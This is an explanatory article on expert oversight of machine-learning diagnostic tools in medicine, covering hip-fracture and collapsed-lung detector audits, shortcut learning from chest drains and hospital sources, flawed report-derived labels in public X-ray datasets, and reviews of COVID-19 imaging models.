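# Expert oversight of machine-learning diagnostic tools in medicine

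## What expert oversight of a diagnostic model is, and the argument for it

A diagnostic model is software that learns from past patient data to detect a disease, classify it or estimate a patient's risk of it. Its developers collect thousands of old cases and label each one with the answer, such as "fracture" or "no fracture". A learning program then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its output agrees with the labels. No one writes down what a fracture looks like, so the model can pick up signs that doctors never described, but it can also pick up things that have nothing to do with disease.

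Expert oversight means that people who know the clinical task examine a diagnostic model and have some say over what happens to it. These domain experts include physicians, nurses, radiographers (the staff who take the images), medical physicists and other specialists. An expert panel is a standing or appointed group of them, usually with technical and other members, that reviews a tool and may advise on it or block it. In the most ambitious version of the proposal, panels are involved from the choice of problem through monitoring after release. The proposal needs justification because clinicians' time is expensive and a model that agrees with its labels 97 times in 100 does not obviously need a committee. Much of the argument for oversight concerns what the usual scores leave out.

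### Scoring a model

Testers score a diagnostic model against a reference standard, which is the best available method of deciding the true diagnosis. For a hip fracture, that might be what the surgeon found. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Most models produce a number between 0 and 1, and the developers pick a threshold above which the number counts as positive. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

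A doctor holding a positive result wants to know something else, namely whether this patient has the disease. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have it, answers that, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested. Take a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity and run it on 1,000 patients:

| | 30% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
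|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients | 300 | 10 |
| Healthy patients | 700 | 990 |
| True alarms | 270 | 9 |
| False alarms | 70 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 270 of 340 = 79% | 9 of 108 = 8% |

If p is the prevalence (the share of tested patients who have the disease), the positive predictive value is (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

The software is the same in both columns. A specialist clinic whose patients are already suspected of having the disease might resemble the first column, and a screening programme for people who feel well might resemble the second. A test set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients resembles neither. The clinic's staff know roughly which column fits their patients.

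### One model from first idea to daily use

A hip-fracture model from Adelaide, Australia, is a useful example because its developers published its failures along with its scores. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of the model on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and then from Stanford University's medical centre in California.

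The choice of problem came from the emergency department. Up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from the first X-ray and go on to further scans, and only about a third of those prove to have a fracture. For those who do, the diagnosis is delayed, and delay is associated with longer hospital stays and more deaths. A useful model would therefore give a definite answer from the first X-ray. Doctors who order the further scans know about this need, which an archive of X-rays doesn't show.

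A badly chosen target can do harm that later accuracy tests will not detect. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, an article on AI in health economics, describes a study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial program that ranked patients for extra care, using cost as a stand-in for medical need. Correcting the target would have raised the percentage of Black patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Cost understates the needs of sick people who struggle to get care, because their bills are small. Clinic staff see patients struggling to get care, but billing records don't show it.

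The Adelaide archive held 64,858 pelvic X-ray studies from 2005 to 2015, which gave 69,344 images of single hips once the team had discarded studies without a frontal view. The team then removed 18,981 hips, more than a quarter, because they contained metal from earlier surgery. The reason was clinical, since a fracture in a hip that has had surgery looks different and is a different kind of injury. A programmer might well have kept these images, because more data usually helps. As a result of the exclusion, the model cannot give an answer for patients with implanted metal.

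The team labelled its test data by combining X-ray reports with later CT and MRI scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up. Surgeons had operated on 585 of the 640 fractures, so most fracture labels did not depend solely on one person's reading of an X-ray. That matters because some hip fractures do not show on X-rays. Other developers take less care over their labels, or at least report less about them. Yu, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease*, reviewed 14 studies of models that outline the parts of the heart on scans. Five did not report who had drawn the reference outlines, and only two measured how much the people drawing them disagreed.

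The danger in training is that a model learns a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a different hip-fracture model on 17,587 X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and it reached an AUC of 0.78. From the same images, they could also train models to identify the scanner (AUC 1.00) and to predict whether the doctor had marked the order "priority" (0.79). They then built test sets that paired each fracture with a fracture-free image from a similar patient. Matching on age and sex lowered the AUC only to 0.76. Also matching on weight for height, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding hospital factors such as the scanner and the order's priority lowered it to 0.52,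 close to chance. The model had been recognising the kinds of patients and visits associated with fractures. Hospital staff can explain why the scanner and the order's priority are linked to fractures, since they send patients with different symptoms along different routes and to different machines.

Badgeley and colleagues ran a similar test on the Adelaide model, and its performance stayed at 0.99. They attribute this partly to its larger number of fractures, its partly hand-checked labels and a first step that crops the image to the hip joint. They also had fewer variables to match on in the Adelaide data, which made the test somewhat easier to pass.

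On 400 emergency X-rays, half of them with fractures, the Adelaide model scored an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Part of that gap comes from how the team scored uncertain answers. A radiologist who answered "likely fracture, needs further imaging" got no credit for spotting the fracture, because the aim was to avoid further imaging. If those answers are counted as positives, the radiologists' AUC rises to 0.985.

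The model had more serious problems in external validation, which tests a model on patients from places that did not supply its training data. At Stanford its AUC was still 0.980, but at the threshold fixed in Adelaide its sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. It missed ten of 40 fractures, compared with nine of 200 in Adelaide. The model still ranked broken hips above sound ones, but many broken hips now scored below the threshold, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the model clinically unusable at Stanford without adjustment. Lowering the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 raised sensitivity to 97.4% but reduced specificity to 87.8%. If 14% of patients had fractures, as among Adelaide's emergency patients, about 57 of every 100 alarms would then be real, compared with about 94 for the model's original performance in Adelaide. The figure of 57 is rough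 because the specificity estimate comes from only 41 unbroken hips.

A radiologist also reviewed all ten of the model's errors on the Adelaide test set and noticed that several were in patients with abnormal bones. Some had Paget's disease, which distorts the texture of bone, and others had badly deformed hip joints. The team then marked every such case among the 400 and found six. The model had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50% against 2.5% overall. Researchers use the term hidden stratification for poor performance on a medically important subgroup that is concealed by a good average. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the team presents the finding as a lead to follow up. But no one had thought to label bone disease beforehand, so an automatic breakdown by age or sex would not have revealed the pattern.

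A hospital that introduces a model must decide who sees its output and when. In the emergency department, doctors often start treatment before a radiologist's formal report arrives, and they read the film on ordinary monitors. The non-radiologists in the study had an AUC of 0.902, so they stand to gain most. They also need to know that the absence of an alert does not rule out a problem in a patient with a metal implant. A hospital can first run a silent evaluation, in which the model processes live patient data but clinicians do not see the results. A drop in performance like the one at Stanford should show up during this evaluation, before anyone relies on the tool. The Adelaide team planned a randomised trial as its next step.

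After a diagnostic model is released, its calibration should be monitored, meaning how well predicted risk matches actual risk. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the disease. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites a study by Kopanitsa of four clinical AI systems in use, in which calibration decayed earlier and more consistently than the ability to rank patients. *Toward universal representations of the living* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that predict acute kidney injury. A hospital that tracks only the AUC, which measures ranking, will therefore miss the decline. Clinicians are likely to be the first to hear of changes that can cause it, such as a new scanner or a new source of referrals. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) propose that users and developers share the monitoring and agree in advance on an error level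 at which the tool is stopped.

### Who can say no

Clinicians work with diagnostic models in four main roles, which differ in how much the clinician can change. In one of them, labelling, the expert supplies answers for the training or test cases but does not help choose the question. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) argues that developers should draw on knowledge beyond what labelling can conveniently capture. The Adelaide case supports this, since a fracture label, however accurate, would not have recorded Paget's disease.

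In consultation, developers ask clinicians for their views through interviews, surveys or prototype trials, then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. *Artificial intelligence research in radiation oncology* (2024) lists what a clinician should contribute: defining the problem, verifying the data, reviewing outputs, diagnosing poor performance and helping with the interface. The list is sensible and covers most of the stages above, but it describes the clinician's part as providing feedback, which a developer is free to ignore.

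In joint design, clinicians help make the decisions about a tool, including what it is for, over repeated rounds of work. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from consultation for this reason in *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, although published papers often blur the two terms.

Another form of oversight is a panel with the power to stop a tool. Its members need not have helped build the tool, and there is some advantage if they haven't, because a clinician who has spent two years designing a tool would find it hard to reject. Some hospitals have such committees, which review a model before staff may use it.

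Expert oversight of a diagnostic model differs from bedside checking, in which a clinician reviews each output and decides about one patient. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction: clinicians keep the final responsibility for each patient, while an audit examines the rules for when staff may act on an output and when a person must confirm it. Bedside checking is a weak substitute for oversight, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when one's own judgement would have been right. Patterns are also hard to see at the bedside. Three missed fractures in patients with abnormal bones, spread over several doctors and months, look like unrelated mistakes.

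Badgeley and colleagues point to a subtler problem. A doctor normally combines a model's score with other facts about the patient, such as age and a recent fall. If the model has already inferred those facts from the image, the doctor unknowingly counts them twice. The team simulated this by combining the image score with patient facts as though the two were independent, and got an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, and combining still beat the patient facts alone (0.79). But the doctor can't correct for the double counting, because the screen doesn't show which facts went into the score.

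### The argument for panels

The case for panels comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A diagnostic model learns whatever goes with its labels, and it has no clinical knowledge with which to tell a sign of disease from an accident of the data.
2. Average scores can hide the failures that result, especially when the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients.
3. Domain experts know things about patients, diseases and hospital routine that expose these failures, often before the tool reaches patients.
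4. That knowledge protects patients only if the experts come in early enough, and with enough authority, to change the tool or stop it.

Conclusion: an expert panel with the power to stop a tool should review it from the choice of problem to monitoring after release.

Liu and colleagues defend the first two premises at length, and the hip-fracture studies support them. The Adelaide evidence on the third is mixed. It took a radiologist to see what the abnormal-bone cases had in common. But ordinary external validation revealed the drop in sensitivity at Stanford, which would have harmed far more people, and anyone with labelled X-rays from a second hospital could have found it. A sceptic could therefore argue for compulsory outside testing instead of a committee. The New York experiment partly supports the third premise. Its method was purely statistical, but it fully exposed the shortcut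 only when the team matched patients on symptoms and hospital routine as well as age and sex, and someone had to think of including symptoms and routine.

The fourth premise has the least support. The radiologist who listed the fracture types for the Adelaide audit belonged to the team that built the model, so one expert on the team, without an outside panel, was enough to start finding flaws. These studies do not settle whether a panel would do better than one good radiologist on the team. Experts can also share a mistake, in which case a panel would endorse it. The conclusion is weaker wherever a routine technical check would have caught a failure just as early, and wherever the experts themselves introduced the error.

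### How often clinicians are involved

In published accounts of clinical AI tools, designers mostly consult clinicians late. Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues (2022), in *Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, found 24 papers from 2015 onwards in which designers described a real clinical AI tool and reported what clinicians thought of it. In 19 of them the designers consulted clinicians mainly at the later stages, and in five they did so throughout. Twelve papers reported feedback only after the design was complete, and nine described asking clinicians before any design work began. The review excluded papers with no clinician feedback, so its counts make consultation look more common than it is. The counts may also miss conversations that designers never wrote up, as the reviewers acknowledge.

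Rambach and colleagues screened 4,318 records, up to February 2026, and found 37 eligible studies in which clinical staff took part in developing or testing AI decision support. These figures don't give a rate of involvement, because a search this broad returns mostly irrelevant papers. Physicians took part in nearly all the studies, nurses in many, and other professions occasionally. Only eight studies described their approach as co-design, co-creation or participatory design. Clinicians influenced which variables were included, how staff annotated the data and how the screen explained the result, but developers mostly made the decisions about the model's design. Most of the studies report no explicit discussion of fairness or bias with the participants, which is a concern given the bias that resulted when one program used cost as a measure of patients' need.

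Neither review measured whether involving clinicians made a model more accurate. Tulk Jesso and colleagues recorded when and how designers asked clinicians for their opinions. Rambach and colleagues write that most of the studies they reviewed were descriptive or conceptual, which limits any conclusion about effectiveness, and that none gave systematic evidence from routine care. The reviews do suggest that the condition in the fourth premise, early involvement with real authority, is rarely met. It is still unknown whether meeting that condition would improve the tools.

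Another objection is that involving experts can be a token gesture. Developers can invite clinicians to a workshop, build what they had already planned, and use the workshop as an endorsement. Rambach and colleagues treat this risk as serious, as does *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define expertise. The review uses the word "deskilling" for projects that engage experts in ways that ignore the breadth of their knowledge. A project makes little use of a cardiologist's expertise if she spends a month drawing outlines on scans with no chance to ask whether the outlines are useful.

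Rambach and colleagues recommend involving clinicians continuously across all stages, with nurses and therapists on an equal footing, and having clinicians help set the tool's goals as well as test its screens. Only five of the 37 studies they reviewed reported paying participants or giving them protected working hours, and without that the work tends to fall to whoever has spare time. Rank can also keep people from speaking up, so one team ran separate sessions for physicians and nurses. Tulk Jesso and colleagues found in their own projects that clinicians say less in large meetings when their supervisors are present. Rambach and colleagues had difficulty tracing design decisions to participants' contributions, so a written record of what the experts asked for and what the developers did about it would be a simple first step.

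## Chest X-rays: a radiologist's audit of a collapsed-lung detector

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, happens when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by passing a tube, called a chest drain, into that space to let the air out. They then take more X-rays to check that the lung is expanding again, and the tube is clearly visible on them.

This routine causes a failure in diagnostic models that testing at other hospitals can miss. In the hip-fracture case, X-rays from a second hospital were enough to expose the fall in sensitivity. But hospitals worldwide put drains into patients with collapsed lungs, so a model that has learned to detect the drain may score well wherever its developers test it.

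### Labels taken from written reports

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, in 2017. A radiologist spending one minute on each image would need about 1,870 hours to label them all, which is most of a working year. The NIH team instead used software to extract labels from the reports radiologists had already written as part of each patient's care. The software searched for the names of 14 findings and tried to skip any that the radiologist had ruled out, as in "no pneumothorax".

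Other large collections got their labels in much the same way, as Rafferty and Rajan (2025) describe in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Collection | Hospital | X-rays | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland | 112,120 | Software reading the reports |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California | 224,316 | Software reading the reports |
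| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 377,110 | Software reading the reports |
| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Alicante | 160,868 | Physicians reading 27% of the reports, software the rest |

Some developers did involve specialists. *Structured dataset documentation* (2021) reports that several radiologists compiled the list of phrases that CheXpert's software searches for, and that radiologists also labelled the validation and test images. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* (2019) describes a similar division of labour, in which the company chose four findings, including pneumothorax, after consulting radiologists and had panels of radiologists settle the test labels. This is a sensible use of scarce expert time, because a model that has learned the software's mistakes will then score worse on the test. For most ChestX-ray14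 images, the software supplied the test labels too, so testing could not expose those mistakes in the same way.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the Adelaide radiologist who later led the hip-fracture audit, checked 50 X-rays for each ChestX-ray14 label. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), she reports that the share showing the labelled finding was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the collection's documentation stated.

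Part of the trouble is that radiologists write reports for a doctor who already knows the patient. They may leave out a finding that everyone on the ward knows about, or one that isn't relevant to the doctor's question, and the software then records it as absent. Some terms are also ambiguous. Emphysema is a lung disease, but "subcutaneous emphysema" is air trapped under the skin, and the collection's emphysema label covered both. Someone who has only the spreadsheet of labels can't see either problem. Oakden-Rayner also noticed that many of the X-rays labelled pneumothorax showed a chest drain.

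### What the drains did to the score

Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) measured the effect in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They tested a publicly available reproduction of a well-known chest X-ray detector on ChestX-ray14. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure. A radiologist then reviewed the model's false alarms and missed cases and found that patients without drains were heavily over-represented among the misses. Oakden-Rayner then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, and 80% did.

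| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is at little further risk from the collapsed lung. The patients a detector could help are those without a drain, and the model performed much worse on them than it did on average.

A hypothetical example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose that 1,000 patients have a collapsed lung, 800 of them have a drain, and a model detects 95% of the patients with drains and 60% of those without. It finds 760 of the 800 treated patients and 120 of the 200 untreated ones, so its developers can truthfully report a sensitivity of 88%, even though it is only 60% for the untreated patients, who are the ones who need to be found. Raising the figure for treated patients to 99% would increase the average to 91% without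 helping any untreated patients.

The shortcut probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Small untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and radiologists often miss them too, so a model that ignored drains might still do worse on these patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this. The cause of the gap matters to anyone trying to repair the model, but much less to a hospital deciding whether to use it, because the model does worse on untreated patients either way.

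Other teams have found the same pattern. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduces the result by a different method. The team asked radiologists which words indicate a drain, searched MIMIC-CXR reports for them, trained a drain detector on the matches and ran it on ChestX-ray14. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that models did better on patients with drains in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. CheXpert comes from a different hospital on the other side of the United States, but a routine external validation there would again have produced an inflated average unless someone had split the patients by treatment.

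Newer kinds of model seem to have the same problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) studied a model that learned from X-rays and report text. They trained a simple classifier on top of it, which had an AUC for pneumothorax of 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. That gap is far smaller than the one from 2020, but it was measured using poor drain labels. For patients without a pneumothorax, the labels came from another model, and when the team looked at five of these images, three marked "no drain" plainly contained one.

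### Three ways of finding a hidden subgroup

The 2020 study also introduced a practical vocabulary for hidden stratification. It tested three methods, each with a different weakness.

In schema completion, specialists list the subgroups that matter before anyone tests the model, then label the test cases by subgroup. The team did this for an earlier version of the Adelaide hip-fracture work. Overall sensitivity was 98.1%, but 90.0% for subtle fractures and 91.1% for cervical fractures, an uncommon type. The method is thorough but slow, and it can't reveal a subgroup the specialists forgot to list. A new treatment that changes how patients look on an X-ray can also make the list out of date.

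In error auditing, a specialist reads through the model's false alarms and misses, looking for something they have in common. The chest drains were discovered this way. Auditing takes less work than labelling every case because the specialist follows up only what looks suspicious. But the result depends on how well the specialist spots patterns, and a rare but dangerous subgroup might contribute only one or two errors that nobody connects.

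In algorithmic measurement, a program does the first sorting. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a standard clustering method to group images that the model represented in similar ways, then compared the groups' error rates. Among the pneumothorax cases, drains were present in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. A programmer could have found these groups without a radiologist, but someone without clinical training would still have had to look at the X-rays and work out what separated them. The team already knew about the drains when it ran the program. The same program found almost nothing useful in a collection of limb X-rays.

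Those limb X-rays also show that a bigger drop in performance isn't necessarily more important. The model's AUC was 0.91 for "abnormal" limbs overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, a bigger drop than for pneumothorax without a drain. The authors think it is unlikely to matter, because worn joints are rarely unexpected or an emergency. Software can calculate both drops, but judging which matters more takes someone who knows what happens to the patients.

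### A commercial detector without the gap

A detector can apparently avoid the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested Annalise CXR, a commercial product from the Australian company Annalise.ai. Its developers had trained it on X-rays labelled for 124 findings, including chest drains. A model that must report the drain and the collapsed lung separately is less likely to confuse them.

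The test used 2,557 chest X-ray examinations from an Australian clinic group and MIMIC-CXR. Three radiologists who specialise in chest imaging independently decided what each one showed. They could consult the patient's earlier and later scans, the written reports and any CT scan. This gives a far better reference standard than labels that software extracts from reports. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981, or 0.986 when the team excluded patients with a drain. For tension pneumothorax, an emergency in which trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe to one side, the figures were 0.997 and 0.998.

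The model did worst on patients who were lying down or propped up, with an AUC of 0.968 for simple pneumothorax. Position was the only tested subgroup that the 124 training labels did not cover, and the team takes this as a hint that detailed labelling helps. The evidence is weak, because a collapsed lung is harder for anyone to see when the patient is lying down.

Annalise.ai paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors worked for the company or were on secondment to it. One of the nine was also among the three radiologists who set the correct answers. The other two authors declared no interests, and one of them was Oakden-Rayner, who had good reason to look hard for the failure she had described. But she had written a review with several of the company's staff the same year, Jones, Buchlak and colleagues (2021), *Chest radiographs and machine learning*. The review now appears as evidence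 on the website of Harrison.ai, which is behind Annalise and later petitioned the US regulator about radiology software.

The limits of the study's design matter more than its funding. It had no external validation, because the test patients came from the same population as the training patients. Only 65 of the simple pneumothoraces had no drain. Seah and colleagues report AUCs but no sensitivity at a fixed threshold. A model can have a high AUC and still miss many cases, as the Adelaide hip model did at Stanford, where it missed a quarter of the fractures. Seah and colleagues also did not train a second model on the same images without the extra labels. The good result could come from the detailed labelling, as they suggest, from a large training set, or from a model already so good at finding collapsed lungs that it gained little from a shortcut.

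### The audit as a procedure

Looking through a model's errors can be something that one curious radiologist does in her spare time. Liu and colleagues, with Oakden-Rayner as a joint senior author, turned it into a procedure that a hospital team could follow, the medical algorithmic audit. They adapted it from a general scheme for auditing AI by Raji and colleagues. It has five steps:

1. Scoping. The auditors write down what the tool is for, what it should improve and which outcomes are so serious that they must never happen. For a collapsed-lung detector, "find the cases that nobody has treated yet" would be a useful thing to write, because it makes the untreated patients the group to test.
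2. Mapping. They trace what happens to a patient before and after the tool gives its answer, and list the ways in which it could fail. They then rank the risks by how severe each failure would be, how often it might occur and how easily staff would notice it.
3. Collecting artifacts. They gather descriptions of the training and test data, earlier evaluations and, if possible, access to the model. Access to its code is rarely necessary. Being able to submit new cases and see the answers gives most of the benefit.
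4. Testing. They read through the errors, measure performance in subgroups and try adversarial testing, which means feeding the model deliberately difficult or altered inputs.
5. Reflection. Developers can retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital that bought the tool can't change the model, but it can add human checks, restrict the tool to certain patients or withdraw it. The auditors write a report and plan the next audit.

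The ranking in the mapping step produces a "risk priority number". In the hip-fracture audit, the team scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 and left out how easy each failure was to notice, because most would have been hard for staff to spot. Liu and colleagues call the number arbitrary. They use it to decide what to look at first, and warn against treating any value as a safe limit. They also warn that testing many subgroups will turn up some differences by chance.

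The audit uses clinical knowledge mainly in scoping, mapping and interpreting errors. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), an editorial that The Lancet Digital Health published with the paper, argues for auditing partly on the ground that people can develop these systems without any clinical knowledge. The audit procedure has been tested less than the tools it is meant for. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with examples, mainly the hip-fracture model, but don't compare hospitals that audit with hospitals that don't. They also acknowledge that the risk-ranking method has known problems with reproducibility, so two competent teams could produce different lists.

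### Which jobs need a specialist

This work mainly requires specialists' time, so it helps to know which parts other people could do. In *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023) had two team members with a background in data science and none in medicine study annotation guidelines and medical tutorials. The two then marked chest drains on 3,709 pneumothorax images from ChestX-ray14 and four kinds of tube on 1,011 PadChest images. Each worked alone at first and recorded how sure they were. For ChestX-ray14, the team kept the 3,543 images on which both were certain.

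The team compared the PadChest markings with the collection's own labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.91 for tracheostomy tubes, which enter through the neck, and 0.72 for chest drains, but only moderate for feeding tubes and breathing tubes. The team also trained a drain detector on the non-experts' ChestX-ray14 labels. Its AUC was 0.926 and 0.896 on two sets of images labeled by a radiologist, compared with 0.921 on test images labeled by the non-experts.

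So a careful person without medical training can learn to mark a drain, at least on images where it is fairly clear. The two students who labelled drains for *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* had no medical imaging experience either. They went through CheXpert until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains, discussing disagreements and discarding images they couldn't settle. Cheplygina and colleagues point out that crowdsourcing workers, who are paid by the task and switch between jobs, might do worse.

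Having a model learn from non-experts' drain markings and then label X-rays itself is riskier. Pedersen and colleagues found faulty drain labels from such a model. It had learned only from patients with a pneumothorax but then labelled patients without one. The non-experts' markings may have been sound, and the errors could have come from applying the model to a different kind of patient.

Cheplygina and colleagues compared the report-derived disease labels in ChestX-ray14 with labels that experts had given to the same images in three later projects. Agreement was moderate at best, and for pneumonia it was slight or absent. Doctors often can't diagnose pneumonia from an X-ray alone, because the diagnosis also depends on symptoms and other tests. Cheplygina and colleagues conclude that non-expert labels can help in training, but that nobody should use them to claim that one model is better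 than another.

The work on chest drains divides in much the same way. Marking the drains took patience and some reading, but it took clinical knowledge to realise that a drain means the patient has already been treated, and that a detector's score on such patients is therefore nearly worthless. Once a radiologist had pointed this out, students and software could measure the effect, and have done so repeatedly. A hospital could reasonably ask a specialist to spend a few days reviewing errors and naming the subgroups, and give most of the marking to trained assistants. It would still need specialists for the reference diagnoses, which are the expensive part.

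### The public collections now

The report-derived labels are still widely used and still poor. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to review 120 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels overall and 20% to 40% of the pneumothorax labels, depending on the radiologist and the dataset.

Some of the disagreement with the labels is ordinary variation between readers, because faint findings on a single frontal X-ray are hard to judge. The two radiologists disagreed with each other about whether to accept the label on roughly a fifth of the images. But the labelling software was clearly responsible for many of the rejected labels. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 images, and the original written report supported the radiologist on 64 of those. In one MIMIC-CXR report, the conclusion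 was that nothing suggested pneumonia, but the software labelled the X-ray as pneumonia. The sample is small, and the radiologists could only agree or disagree, with no way to record doubt. Even so, testing a model against these labels is a poor measure of how well it detects pneumothorax.

Rafferty and Rajan also trained seven types of model on each of the four collections in turn and tested them on the others. One model's average AUC fell from 0.921 on ChestX-ray14 to 0.723 on PadChest, 0.652 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.516 on CheXpert, barely better than guessing. The drop may come partly from the labels, since a model can't do well on a second collection if "pneumonia" means something different there. Changing the type of model didn't help consistently, and performance depended more on which pair of collections the team used for training and testing.

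When the team trained a model to identify which of the four collections an X-ray came from, using only the image, it was almost always right. Differences in scanners, image processing and the text printed on the films probably reveal the source. A model that can recognise the hospital can use it as a shortcut for diagnosis when one hospital supplies most of the sick patients, as happened with many COVID-19 imaging models in 2020 and 2021.

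## COVID-19 imaging models of 2020 and 2021

Two years before the pandemic, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much recognising which hospital an X-ray came from can inflate a pneumonia model's score. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. A model trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals.

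That combined score overstated how well the model detected pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The combined figure was higher because the model also got credit for ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which does not require detecting pneumonia. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. In Indiana, which supplied no training data for this model, the AUC was 0.815, but this estimate is rough because only 39 patients there had pneumonia.

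The team also trained a model to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was wrong on 14 of about 30,000 images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between those two hospitals. When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose, but its score in Indiana did not.

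Many COVID-19 models used datasets in which all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the other images came from another, so a model could classify every image correctly by recognising its source.

### The rush to build detectors

Doctors diagnose COVID-19 mainly with RT-PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material in a swab. In early 2020 the tests were scarce and slow and missed some infected people, so researchers turned to X-rays and CT scans. *Mapping the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Applications against COVID-19*, a March 2020 survey, found that most clinical AI work on the disease concerned diagnosis from images. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems* describes widespread news in February and March of a system that read CT scans in 15 seconds with over 90% accuracy, followed by several months of silence.

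An early warning came from *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), a living review, which reviewers update as new papers appear. They rated each model's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in the study made its reported performance misleading.

| Search up to | Models reviewed | Models based on imaging | Models at low risk of bias |
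|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April 2020 | 66 | 34 | 0 |
| 1 July 2020 | 232 | 75 | 0 |
| 17 February 2021 | 606 (prognosis only) | not comparable | 29 |

In April 2020 the reviewers advised against using any of the models in practice. The last row covers only models that predict who will fall ill or get worse, because Wynants and colleagues had by then stopped appraising diagnostic models. They stopped because tests for the virus had become widely available after the summer of 2020. The shortage of tests that justified most of the image detectors had lasted a few months in many places, which is a short time to build a medical device and test it properly.

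### How many models survived review

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) focused on chest X-rays and CT scans. The team searched for papers and preprints that appeared between 1 January and 3 October 2020, and included models for prognosis as well as diagnosis.

| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
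| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant by title and abstract | 415 |
| Relevant after reading the full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough to review in detail | 61 |
| Describing a model fit for clinical use | 0 |

The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, has 62 papers in the second-to-last row and again has zero in the last.

The biggest cut, from 319 papers to 61, was based on documentation. The reviewers checked 254 papers on deep learning (models built from many-layered networks) against eight required items from CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and rejected 215. Of those, 61% did not adequately explain how the team had chosen its final model, and 58% how it had prepared the images. The reviewers acknowledge that a paper that fails this check may still describe a good model, and they excluded papers from *Radiology* and *Cell* on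 these grounds. The University of Cambridge therefore overstated the result a little when it said in a press release that none of more than 300 models was suitable. Roberts and colleagues examined about 60 closely and found all of them inadequate. The other papers did not give enough information to judge their models.

Fifty-four of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one of four areas (patient selection, inputs, outcome labels and analysis). The other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. Patient selection was the weakest area, with 45 papers at high risk and six at low risk.

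### The recurring faults, and who would have caught them

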